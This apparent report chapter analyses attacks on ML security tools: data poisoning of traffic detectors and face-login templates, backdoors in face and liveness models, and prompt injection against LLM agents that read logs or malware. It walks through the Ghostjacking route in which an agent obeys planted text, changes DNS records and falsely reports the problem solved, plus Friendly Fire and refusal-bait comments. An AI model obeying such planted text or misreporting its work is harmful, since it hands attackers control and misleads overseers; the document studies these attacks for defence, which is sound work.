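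The attacker in this experiment controlled one hub and planned to flood a particular route. For a week before the flood, the hub sent extra junk traffic along that route in varying amounts. PCA picks out the patterns with the most variation, so the junk traffic pulled those patterns towards the route and made the later flood look more like ordinary traffic.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. When junk traffic raised the volume on the affected links by 4% on average, it missed twice as many, and when junk raised the volume by 10%, it missed 24%. The most effective method added more junk when the hub was busier than usual, which required the attacker to watch the hub's traffic. Adding junk at random times was less effective.

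A patient attacker could do better with the Boiling Frog strategy. Raising the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, or about 16% in total (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), gave a 50% chance of evading detection. Each week's data made the next increase look normal. Setting PCA to keep more patterns, an obvious fix, did not protect the detector.

How easily a detector can be poisoned also depends on what it measures. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The detectors used autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce normal data, and raised an alarm when the reproduction was poor. Kravchik and Shabtai could poison them only for a limited range of attack types and sizes. One plausible reason is that physical measurements constrain each other. A tank's water level has to agree with the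 flow in and out, which leaves less room for gradual change than network traffic volume does.

### Adding a second face to a template

People grow beards, age and buy new glasses, so some face login systems add a picture to the user's template after a successful login. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how an impostor could use these updates to get their own face accepted alongside the owner's.

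One attack on face recognition is designed for an impostor who can stand in front of the camera and has one photo of the owner, for instance from social media. The impostor wears glasses with a printed colour pattern, like those in *Accessorize to a Crime*. The first pair makes the impostor's face similar enough to the owner's for the system to accept it, and the system adds the picture to the owner's template. The system now accepts a slightly wider range of faces, so with the next pair the impostor can look a little less like the owner. This repeats until the system accepts the impostor without glasses.

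The researchers simulated this with 1,000 pairs of impostors and victims on three published face recognition networks. They counted an attack as successful if the system then accepted at least half of the impostor's ordinary photos. The success rate depended heavily on how the system compared faces. The table shows the results for FaceNet, one of the networks, when the impostor knew how it worked.

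| How the system compares a new picture | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored pictures | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With an average that favours recent pictures | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the closest stored picture | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Favouring recent pictures has the same effect as a small n in the moving-centre detector, because each new picture counts for more. Comparing with the closest picture is even weaker, because a single accepted fake can be close enough to the impostor's face to let the impostor in.

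The owner would probably not notice the attack. The system kept all the old pictures, so it rejected the owner hardly more often than before. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the system replaced old pictures with new ones and, after about ten fakes, rejected the real user more than 90% of the time. A user who can't log in may enrol again, which would undo the attack.

An impostor who designed the glasses on a different network succeeded only about 15% of the time, and most failures occurred because the system rejected even the first pair. The researchers also added the glasses to photos with software instead of printing them, and this attack needs finer control than an ordinary impersonation.

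Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a defence. Successive fakes all move the template towards the same face, whereas genuine updates usually move it in varying directions. The system can therefore measure the angle between consecutive updates and reject those that point in nearly the same direction. At the researchers' setting, this caught more than 99% of attacks by the second fake, before the impostor could log in reliably. It also flagged about 7% of genuine updates, and up to 14% when the user wore glasses or sunglasses, which change the numbers representing the face in a consistent direction. These errors are not very serious, because the user can still log in and only the template update is skipped.

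Another solution is to require a second proof of identity before each update. According to the same researchers, Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, required the user's PIN or password before changing a template. An impostor without either can't change the template this way, but the user has to type more.

### Backdoors in face recognition and liveness checks

Template poisoning affects one user's account, but a backdoor in the network itself can affect every account that relies on it. To plant one, an attacker adds photos of people with a chosen accessory to the training data and labels them all as one person. The network learns to identify anyone wearing the accessory as that person, and it works normally when the accessory is absent. Wahida and colleagues describe a less obvious version in which the trigger is as subtle as a make-up pattern and the labels are correct, so checking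 each photo against its label reveals no mistake.

In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to find the trigger in an already corrupted network. They built 50 such networks, each with a different trigger, such as red sunglasses, a bow tie or a false moustache. On average the networks misidentified 99% of photos with the trigger but correctly identified 98% of ordinary ones.

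An algorithm first searches for a patch of colour that makes the network give the same name to any face it is added to. The patch doesn't look like a real object, so the software then compares it with a catalogue of accessories, pastes the best matches onto faces and ranks them by how often they fool the network.

| Test | Two-stage search: trigger in top five guesses | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
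| One accessory, 50 in the catalogue | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, 151 objects in the catalogue | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

A brute-force search pastes every object onto the photos at many sizes and positions. The two-stage search has a larger advantage over brute force when the catalogue is bigger, because it uses the patch to choose which objects to look for. The catalogue contained the same kinds of object that the researchers had used as triggers, but in different pictures. A trigger outside the catalogue, such as a tattoo, would be harder to identify. A wrong guess can still be useful, since for two-accessory triggers the objects the search chose fooled the network 89% of the time on average.

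A buyer has a harder problem, because the buyer doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor. On 10 clean and 10 corrupted networks, the method flagged 94% of the corrupted ones and half of the clean ones. If one supplied network in 100 had a backdoor, a flagged network would have about a 2% chance of being corrupted (0.0094/0.5044). Raj, Pal and Arora suggest that the clean networks had accidental backdoors, so they also gave one name to many people who wore some accessory. That would be a defect worth knowing about, but not evidence of an attack.

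Most of the networks in this research choose among a fixed list of people, as did the networks that the printed glasses fooled. A bank's customers were probably never in the training data, so an attacker can't simply link a pair of sunglasses to a customer's name. The backdoor would have to distort the comparison between faces, for instance by making the network produce nearly the same list of numbers for everyone who wears the trigger. Two wearers would then match each other, but an impostor would still need the stored template to contain the trigger.

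Attackers can also target the liveness check, since its model only classifies faces as "live" or "fake" and doesn't have to recognise individual customers. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) chose one picture of a face on a screen and used a neural network to hide its features in photos of living people. The altered photos looked almost unchanged and kept the correct label "live". A liveness model trained on them could then accept the chosen picture as a living person.

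| Liveness model and dataset | Share of photos the attacker altered | Trigger accepted as live | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 100% | 12.7% | 19.1% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 100% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 43% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues call this a realistic threat that administrators would struggle to notice, but the shares in the table suggest a narrower danger. Hardly any outsider could replace half of a company's training photos, but a firm that supplies the whole dataset could. The error also rose by about half in the first experiment, which a careful buyer might notice. The trigger was a particular image, so the attacker may have to choose a victim before the developer trains the model.

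Wahida and colleagues propose screening photos both before training and at login. Five models that can interpret images and text vote on whether a photo contains a trigger, and software then adds small corrections to flagged photos to cancel the trigger's effect. They report 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned images on three datasets. That result applies only to the triggers they tested, and an attacker who knew of the screening could choose triggers that the five models tend to miss.

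### Poisoned traffic classifiers and shared detectors

Backdoors can also work in classifiers of network traffic. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can add training traffic but can't change its labels. The attacker works out which features the classifier relies on, then sends harmless traffic with an unusual combination of those features, such as a particular pattern of connection sizes and timings. The developer correctly labels this traffic harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless traffic. The attacker later adds the same combination to malicious traffic. The researchers found that this could work even when a very small share of the data was poisoned. They also designed triggers that resembled ordinary traffic, so that a search for odd records would miss them.

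Some organisations use federated learning to train detectors together without exchanging their logs. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which averages them into a common model. This protects private data, but the server can't inspect the records behind each change.

If 100 participants each send an honest change, each change counts for a hundredth of the average. But a dishonest participant can send a change 100 times too large, which averaging shrinks to the size the participant wanted. One participant could then decide what the shared model learns.

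An attacker may not need to control a participant. Nguyen and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020) considers detectors that learn from the traffic of household devices such as cameras. In each home, the gateway that connects the devices to the internet trained its own copy of a shared model. An infected device mixed small amounts of attack traffic into its normal traffic, and the shared model gradually learned to accept the attack. Because the gateways trained their copies as intended, their changes looked much like any other participant's and got past existing defences.

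*Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, from the Finnish security company F-Secure, describes attacks on a shared model that learns how often one program starts another. In one method, an attacker who contributes data to the model reports many rare launches but never mentions the program they plan to use. Suppose the model flags the rarest 1% of launches, which is 10 out of 1,000 kinds, and the attacker's launch is the tenth rarest. If the attacker invents 200 kinds that are rarer still, the model flags 12 out of 1,200, all of them invented, and misses the real launch.

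### Experiments and known attempts

The success rates above come from experiments on recorded traffic and photo collections, and the researchers often gave the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. The experiments show that poisoning can work, but not how often anyone attempts it.

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Google noticed these campaigns, so his account doesn't establish that they succeeded. Kaspersky was accused of uploading fake malware samples, which would also count as poisoning, but it denied the accusation, and the alleged aim was not to hide an attack. Neither case involved face login or a detector that learns what is normal on a company's network.

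A successful poisoning attack could be hard to recognise. Each poisoned record looks ordinary, and a detector with a fixed n doesn't need to keep the records that moved its centre. An organisation investigating a break-in may therefore be unable to tell whether the detector missed it because of poisoning or because it closely resembled normal traffic.

### Recording where data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each item of training data came from, who collected it, when, and who labelled it. If a company discovers that an intruder controlled a laptop from March to May, it can use this record to remove everything that laptop contributed and retrain the model. Without the record, the company has to either keep the poisoned data or discard the whole dataset.

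The publisher of a public dataset can provide a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking downloads against these fingerprints would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures, but it would also reject pictures that a website had resized for harmless reasons. It would not detect pictures that were poisoned before the publisher calculated the fingerprints.

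Provenance also can't show that a record is truthful, since a log can be traced to the right laptop even when that laptop is infected. The organisation can ask a supplier which data went into its model and who trained it, but usually has to trust the answer. Further training on the organisation's own data may weaken a backdoor, but may also leave it intact, because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to change how the model responds to it.

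### Delaying and limiting what a model learns

Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before updating a detector. The organisation would then estimate how many false alarms the updated detector would raise, and apply the update only if that number is acceptable. For the estimate, it needs a separate sample of traffic that it knows to be clean.

A longer quarantine gives staff more time to discover intrusions. If the company holds data for 30 days before training on it, it can remove the traffic of any machine it finds to be infected in that time. But its baseline is then always a month out of date, which causes false alarms whenever work patterns change. An intruder who stays hidden for more than 30 days also still gets data into training.

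Robust statistics reduce the effect of any poisoned data that remains. Suppose a computer uploads 10 megabytes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker makes it upload 20 megabytes in one hour out of ten. The mean rises from 10 to 11. The median, the middle value when the hourly totals are sorted, rises only to about 10.3, and it would rise no further even if the attacker uploaded 200 megabytes in those hours. The attacker has to supply more than half of the data to move the median to any value they choose.

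Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, applied this idea to the backbone detector. They replaced ordinary PCA with a version that gives less weight to extreme measurements, and chose the alarm threshold by a similarly robust method. The new detector performed almost as well as the old one on clean data and much better on poisoned data. However, robust methods also give less weight to rare but legitimate activity, such as a yearly backup, and may keep raising alarms about it.

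An organisation can also cap how far one update may move a model. In federated learning, the server can shrink any change whose size |Δ| exceeds a limit S:

Δ′ = Δ × min(1, S/|Δ|)

With 100 participants and S = 1, the dishonest member who sent a change of size 100 can now move the average by at most 0.01 in each round. Moving the model by 2 would take at least 200 rounds, and the other members' data would pull it back during that time. The server can also discard changes that differ too much from the rest, as F-Secure suggests for suspect local models, but it might then discard honest changes from a hospital among 99 banks because the hospital's network is different.

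A cap of this kind slows a patient attacker but does not stop them. If the moving-centre detector may shift by at most 0.02 a day, an attacker who needs a shift of 2 can still achieve it in 100 days. The organisation can also limit the total distance from the last version that a person approved, say to 0.5, and freeze the centre at that limit until someone has reviewed what the detector now accepts that it used to flag. This catches both slow and fast poisoning, but it also stops the detector from adapting automatically to large legitimate changes. When employees moved to remote work in 2020, for example, staff would have had to approve several updates in quick succession.

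## Misleading language models that read logs and alerts

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker only has to get the right words into the logs, files or emails that a language model processes for analysts, and needs no access to the model's training data.

### How an outsider's words reach the model

Besides email subject lines and file names, an attacker can choose the page address that a web server records with each request and the username that a login system records with each attempt. In August 2026 the security company Tenet showed at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, how such text can reach an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and operate other software. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes the route through Cloudflare, whose firewall screens traffic for many websites:

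1. The attacker sends a website a request that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The firewall blocks the request and copies it word for word into a log.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent's software gives the model the log together with the analyst's question.
5. The agent treats the attacker's words as part of its task. It changes the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find the company, so that web traffic and email go to the attacker. It then reports the problem as solved.

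The firewall works as designed throughout, and the attack reaches the model through the firewall's log. The last step requires an agent that can change the company's settings. A model that only answers questions can do less damage, but an attacker can still try to make it give a wrong answer or none at all.

| Effect | What the attacker wants | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | The model calls a malicious file harmless | Anyone who acts on the model's verdict |
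| Refusal or stall | The model stops before it reaches the malicious part | Organisations that let unexamined files through |
| Misuse of tools | The model runs a command or changes a setting | Organisations that let the model act |

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Websites had a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the command language SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. If it pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type characters that end the name and begin a new command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the website sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The command can't change after that, so the database treats the text as a name whatever it contains.

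Language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in it telling the model to approve the application, the model may follow that sentence.

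Researchers are working on software that detects injection attempts, training that makes models favour instructions over data, and markers that show a model where the data begins and ends. David C argues that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. The markers, for example, are tokens in the same sequence as the data, so they can make a model less likely to follow planted text but can't guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

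He therefore prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has permission into doing it for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it does, and that an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without the model.

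This argument applies to current models, and a future one might keep instructions and data apart. Attackers can also talk human analysts into mistakes, but wording that deceives one copy of a model may deceive every copy. David C expects the problem to get worse before it improves. SQL injection attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 because developers had put databases behind most websites before they learned to protect them. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their software in the same way.

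### False "harmless" verdicts

Some malware authors already include text aimed at AI tools. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports what Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found in malware from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos confirmed four families, with 84 samples in total, that contain sentences meant to influence automated analysis. The families are FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

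The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author began it with a comment, a note that the computer ignores when running the script. The comment tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) adds that Talos traced one such evasion text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. That text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of the first confirmed case of attackers using it.

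In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of runs. Since the text takes almost no effort to add, even a low success rate could be worthwhile for the attacker, unless the text makes the malware easier to catch. Fetterman argues that it does, because text must be readable to influence a model, and defenders can search for readable text. A simple rule that looked for FRUITSHELL's comment would flag all ten scripts, even though their malicious code differs.

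The protection an organisation gets from repeating the analysis depends on why the runs differ. If each analysis of a file has an independent 35% chance of going wrong, the chance that three analyses all go wrong is only about 4% (0.35³). If the text always deceives the model about some files and never about others, repetition doesn't help, and the organisation needs a different kind of check.

The 84 samples don't indicate how common the practice is, because Talos searched for files with this kind of text and may have missed wording that nobody anticipated.

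Researchers at Cloudflare tested seven models and found that reassuring comments making up less than 1% of a file cut detection of malicious code nearly in half, according to Techzine's *Cloudflare*. Much larger amounts backfired because the models flagged the repetition as abnormal. The models were also more suspicious of comments in some languages than in others, whatever the comments said, which could mean extra false alarms for a company whose programmers write in those languages. In some cases the researchers cut detection to 12% by placing the malicious code inside a large software library. The amount of harmless code alone seems to have lowered detection, so removing planted comments would not solve that problem.

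### Refusals and stalls

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers have begun to exploit this. *GuardBreaker* (2026), published in August by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script contains a comment that asks for help with building a nuclear weapon and has no effect when the script runs. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before reading the rest of the script, which downloads a program for installing further malware.

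The group usually targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. ESET thinks the comment suggests that the group expected its target to use AI. This is plausible because the group's malware has checked for established analysis tools in other attacks, but the group could equally have added the comment just in case, without knowing anything about the target's defences. ESET doesn't claim that the comment stopped a scanner.

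Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials for catching intruders, has tested a similar trick against AI attackers. It placed a short text inside a decoy to trigger refusals, then told AI agents to attack an imitation of a company's cloud network. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports 152 runs with five models. The agents completed at least one of ten possible attacks in 91% of runs without the text and 15% of runs with it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

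A few words can therefore stop a capable model in the middle of a long task. A malware scanner might be harder to stop because its task is legitimate, whereas Tracebit's agents were already carrying out an attack when they read the text. The wording that worked also depended on the model, as references to dangerous biology stopped Western models and politically sensitive topics written in Chinese stopped Chinese ones. An attacker would have to guess which model the target uses or include several texts. Tracebit has not yet tested models with their safety training removed.

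Attackers can also try to overload a model with text. ESET mentions a software package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

### Turning an agent's tools against its owner

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack it calls Friendly Fire. Its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, targeted Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that write and check software. Companies use such agents to check outside code for security flaws, so the agents have to read text written by strangers. Both agents offer a mode in which an AI classifier decides which commands can run without the user's approval. The researchers used standard installations with this mode switched on (The Hacker News, 2026).

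Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a public software library for finding places on a map, and added a malicious program that the library never used. They also added decoy source code that made the program look like a genuine security checker, and documentation that recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script started the malicious program.

They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking. This gave the researchers control of the computer. The attack worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers had designed it for Claude Code and didn't need to change it for Codex.

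The documentation contained only the sort of advice that many software projects give their contributors, with no explicit instruction to the model. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library's code contained any prompt injection, neither found the planted text. This weakens Fetterman's point that planted text is always detectable, because defenders can always read the text but may not be able to tell it from ordinary documentation. Cruder text is easier to catch. When the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing software, added an instruction telling AI agents to delete tests and code, Claude Code detected it and stopped, though some other agents did not.

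As a precaution, organisations can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. AI Now argues that this may not be enough because attackers can exploit flaws in the sandbox, and it cites two published vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox. Milanov and Khlaaf did not attempt an escape, so their experiment does not show how well careful isolation would contain the attack. Even without escaping, the attacker would control any data and passwords in the sandbox.

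Tenet reports that its attack through Cloudflare's logs succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, using Cloudflare's recommended settings. It also claims that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That figure appears to be based on market share, since 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet attacked in a similar way. But a company is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the logs and act on them, and market share doesn't measure how many do. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, as SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* notes, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

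### Treating planted text as evidence

Fetterman wants developers to build AI malware analysis tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. If David C is right, developers can't fully enforce this rule inside the model, so they have to enforce part of it in the ordinary software around it.

That software can mark where the sample's text begins and ends, which David C says makes injection harder. It can also restrict the model's answer to a few fixed choices, such as "malicious", "suspicious" and "nothing found". Planted text may still change which answer the model gives, but the model can't pass on the attacker's words. This restriction matters because passing text through a second model doesn't make it safe. In Tenet's attack on Sentry, a service that records software errors, Sentry's own AI read a fake error report containing a fake repair and repeated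 the repair as its own conclusion. A coding agent acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code.

An organisation can also treat a refusal, or an instruction inside a sample, as a warning sign. A script that fetches software has no good reason to contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon. A comment like GuardBreaker's gets the malware through if the software around the model treats a refusal as "nothing found", but it draws attention to the malware if the software holds the file for an analyst.

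Harmless files also contain text for AI models, including prompts for chatbots and instructions for coding assistants, so Talos's search tool, CAIRN, has three levels of confidence. The lowest records only that a file contains AI-related text, the middle one requires a combination of signs, and the highest is for confirmed malware families. If a company scans 50,000 files a day and 0.2% of the harmless ones contain such text, about 100 would trigger a warning daily. Those files warrant a closer look, but blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work.

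Lists of forbidden phrases are also weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C warns against relying on such lists and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. A list would still catch attackers who copy each other's text, as those who reused FRUITSHELL's comment did.

### Keeping checks that planted text can't influence

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, such as raising an alarm whenever a script downloads a program from an unknown website and starts it. Because the check doesn't interpret language, no sentence in the script can change the rule. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, told Help Net Security that AI analysis needs such layers around it, including behavioural analysis, reputation systems and human experts. He added that some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

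How an organisation combines a fixed rule with a language model matters as much as having both. Suppose the rule catches 60% of malicious files, and the model catches 95%, or only 65% when the files contain planted text. Suppose also that the model's misses are independent of the rule's.

| Arrangement | Malicious files missed, no planted text | Malicious files missed, planted text |
|---|---|---|
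| Rule only | 40% | 40% |
| Either the rule or the model can raise an alarm | 2% | 14% |
| The model reviews the rule's alarms and can close them | 43% | 61% |

When attackers plant misleading text in logs or alerts, a model that can close alarms leaves the company worse off than having no model. Yet companies often buy these models to close alarms. If either the rule or the model can raise an alarm, the company misses far fewer attacks but has to deal with false alarms from both. A compromise is to let the model decide which alarms analysts see first, but give it no control over the rule's most serious alarms.

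### No privileged action after reading untrusted text

David C considers limiting what the system can do more important than trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He recommends a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the Cloudflare attack, a stranger wrote the blocked request. No company lets strangers edit its DNS records, so an agent that has read the request shouldn't be able to edit them either. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of the security company Salt Security, told ITPro that Friendly Fire was one of four attacks in two months that relied on untrusted text reaching an agent that could run commands.

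A company can apply the principle by dividing the work. A model with no tools reads the logs and returns its finding in a fixed form. A separate program, which never sees the raw logs, then makes any changes within limits set in advance. This saves less time than having one agent investigate and repair a problem, and a fixed form can't describe every problem.

Requiring a person to approve each command is a weaker safeguard. Tenet recommends it, but the AI Now Institute warns in its accompanying recommendations that people who must approve many requests under time pressure stop judging them properly. The person may also rely on the agent's explanation of why the command is needed, and the planted text may have influenced that explanation.

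AI Now goes further and advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can run code or reach critical systems, or if its output informs security decisions. The last condition would rule out most uses of language models for sorting alerts. Friendly Fire is good evidence against letting such agents run code, but it is less informative about models that can only make recommendations. Talos and Cloudflare measured the risk from those models more directly, and it is substantial. An organisation can limit this risk by never letting a model's "harmless" verdict cancel another alarm.

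## Overloading, copying or taking over the security model

Keeping every alarm open protects an organisation from a deceived model, but it also gives analysts more alerts to read, and an attacker can deliberately add to the queue. Analysts may then fail to act on real attacks even if the detector identifies every one.

### Provoking alarms until nobody reads them

Detectors flag activity that looks like an attack, whether or not it does any harm. An attacker who knows roughly what a detector looks for can set it off with harmless traffic, such as a request that resembles a known attack on software the company doesn't use.

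The company in the earlier example receives about 1,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real. If an attacker provokes another 9,000, the share of real alerts falls from about 8% to about 0.9%.

| Provoked alerts a day | All alerts | Share that are real | Hours needed to review them all | Real alerts among 200 read at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,090 | 8.3% | 91 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 2,090 | 4.3% | 174 | 9 |
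| 9,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% | 841 | 2 |

If an intrusion sets off five alerts and analysts read 200 alerts a day at random, enough extra alerts can cut the chance that they read at least one of the five from 64% to 10%.

Because the attacker designs the provoked alerts to look serious, ranking alerts won't reliably put them at the bottom, and raising the threshold won't reliably filter them out. Suppose provoked alerts score as high as real ones, and ordinary false alarms score lower. To get back to 1,090 alerts a day, the company would have to remove all 1,000 ordinary false alarms and 88% of everything else. Only about 11 of the 90 real alerts would remain, so the detection rate would fall from 90% to 11% without the attacker altering the model.

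Flooding analysts with alerts has drawbacks for the attacker. Software can group 9,000 alerts from one machine into a single case, so the attacker must use many addresses or trigger many kinds of alert. A sudden flood also warns the company that someone is targeting it. A slow increase over several months is less noticeable, and analysts may decide that the rule producing the alerts is faulty and switch it off.

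The same tactic works on people who approve logins. Uber said after a break-in in September 2022 that an attacker with a contractor's stolen password had tried to log in repeatedly. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. A login risk model that requires a second proof of identity for suspicious attempts can trigger these requests for an attacker, and a better model would trigger them more reliably. Typing in a code is safer than pressing a button, because the user can't approve a login by reflex.

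### Locking out legitimate users

An attacker can disrupt a company by making honest users look suspicious, because many systems lock an account after a few failed logins. If a company has 5,000 employees and locks accounts after three failures, an attacker with a list of usernames needs 15,000 wrong passwords to lock out everyone. At one attempt a second, that takes just over four hours. If each lock expires after 30 minutes, the attacker needs about eight attempts a second to keep every account locked.

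A risk model can also lock out legitimate users without a fixed rule. Suppose a model blocks logins that score 50 or more, and adds 40 points if someone has recently failed to log in to the account from abroad. An employee's login that would normally score 15 then scores 55, and the employee can't get in.

The organisation can avoid much of this by counting failed logins against the device or address they came from instead of the account. Attackers can then get only their own machines blocked, unless they share an internet address with legitimate users. The organisation can also ask for a second proof of identity instead of blocking the login. This delays an employee whose account is under attack by a few seconds, but it also lets the attacker send that employee repeated approval requests, as in the Uber case.

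Some network detectors respond automatically, for instance by disconnecting a computer that seems infected. An attacker who can make the payroll server look infected can therefore get it disconnected. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, discussed such systems in a 2026 interview with Grant Powell for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. She expects automated responses to be essential where attacks move faster than people can react, but she warned that relying on them too much could bring "exploitable automation", and said they need carefully limited permissions. For example, a detector might be allowed to disconnect any laptop but need a person's approval to disconnect a server. She added that the person approving a decision has to understand it, which is hard for an analyst with 10,090 alerts.

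NCSC's *Machine learning principles* recommends that designers ask what would happen if a model's error rate suddenly rose, and how they would find out. They can't rely on the model's own measure of error. A detector that receives 9,000 provoked events may show no error, because each event does resemble an attack.

### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who wants to practise evading a model in private needs a copy of it. For a simple model, the attacker can work out an exact copy from the answers. Suppose an email filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

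s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the email contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. If an email scores 62 and the same email with "invoice" added scores 69, the weight of "invoice" is 7. An attacker can work out the whole model from the scores of one starting email and one more email for each word, so copying a filter with 10,000 words takes 10,001 emails.

If the filter reveals only whether it delivered an email, each email gets one of two answers. Finding which of 1,000 possible values a weight has then takes at least ten answers, because 2^10 = 1,024, and recovering the whole filter takes about 100,000.

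The attacker can't solve for a neural network's parameters this easily, and usually trains a substitute g instead. Given the recorded inputs x₁, x₂, … and their scores s₁, s₂, …, the attacker chooses the substitute's parameters φ to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (g(xᵢ; φ) − sᵢ)²

Even an imperfect copy of the filter helps an attacker. If 80% of the emails that pass the copy also pass the real filter, the attacker sets off an average of 0.25 alarms before the first success (0.2/0.8), compared with 99 in Krasser's example of blind attempts.

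Researchers showed in 2019 that this works against a commercial product. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database of software flaws, describes a weakness in Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' email. The product wrote its scores into email headers, the technical data that travels with a message and that mail programs normally hide. An attacker could collect these scores to build a copy of the classifier, learn what scored well and write malicious emails that did too. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, links to slides from the 2019 edition of DerbyCon, a security conference. Neither entry reports that criminals used the method.

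The flaw affected versions up to 8 September 2019. INCIBE lists its severity as 3.7 out of 10 (low), and as 4.3 (medium) on an older scale. The low rating makes sense because the scores alone don't give an attacker access to anything. But a company that repairs its most severe flaws first would fix this one late, even though it could weaken the filter against every future email. Removing the scores from the headers would slow copying but not prevent it, since an attacker with a mailbox behind the same product could still see which emails arrived.

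Some attackers can prepare an attack without querying the company's model. The NCSC warns that if a company reveals which public model it adapted, an attacker can develop an attack on that public model and then try it on the company's version. It doesn't recommend complete secrecy, because sharing designs and findings also helps defenders.

Email filters, malware scanners and logins are better targets for copying than intrusion detectors, whose alerts outsiders rarely see.

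### Adding noise to confuse a prober

A defender can try to make the answers misleading. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, propose a defence against attackers who study an intrusion detector through signs such as its response times. It works in three steps:

1. The defence records normal traffic features, processor use and response times.
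2. When the processor use or response times change abruptly, it looks for features that have moved away from normal, because an attacker may be testing them.
3. It adds random noise to the features before the detector scores them, and adds more to the features that have moved furthest.

The noise for feature i is a random number between −εᵢ and εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε_base + α·δᵢ

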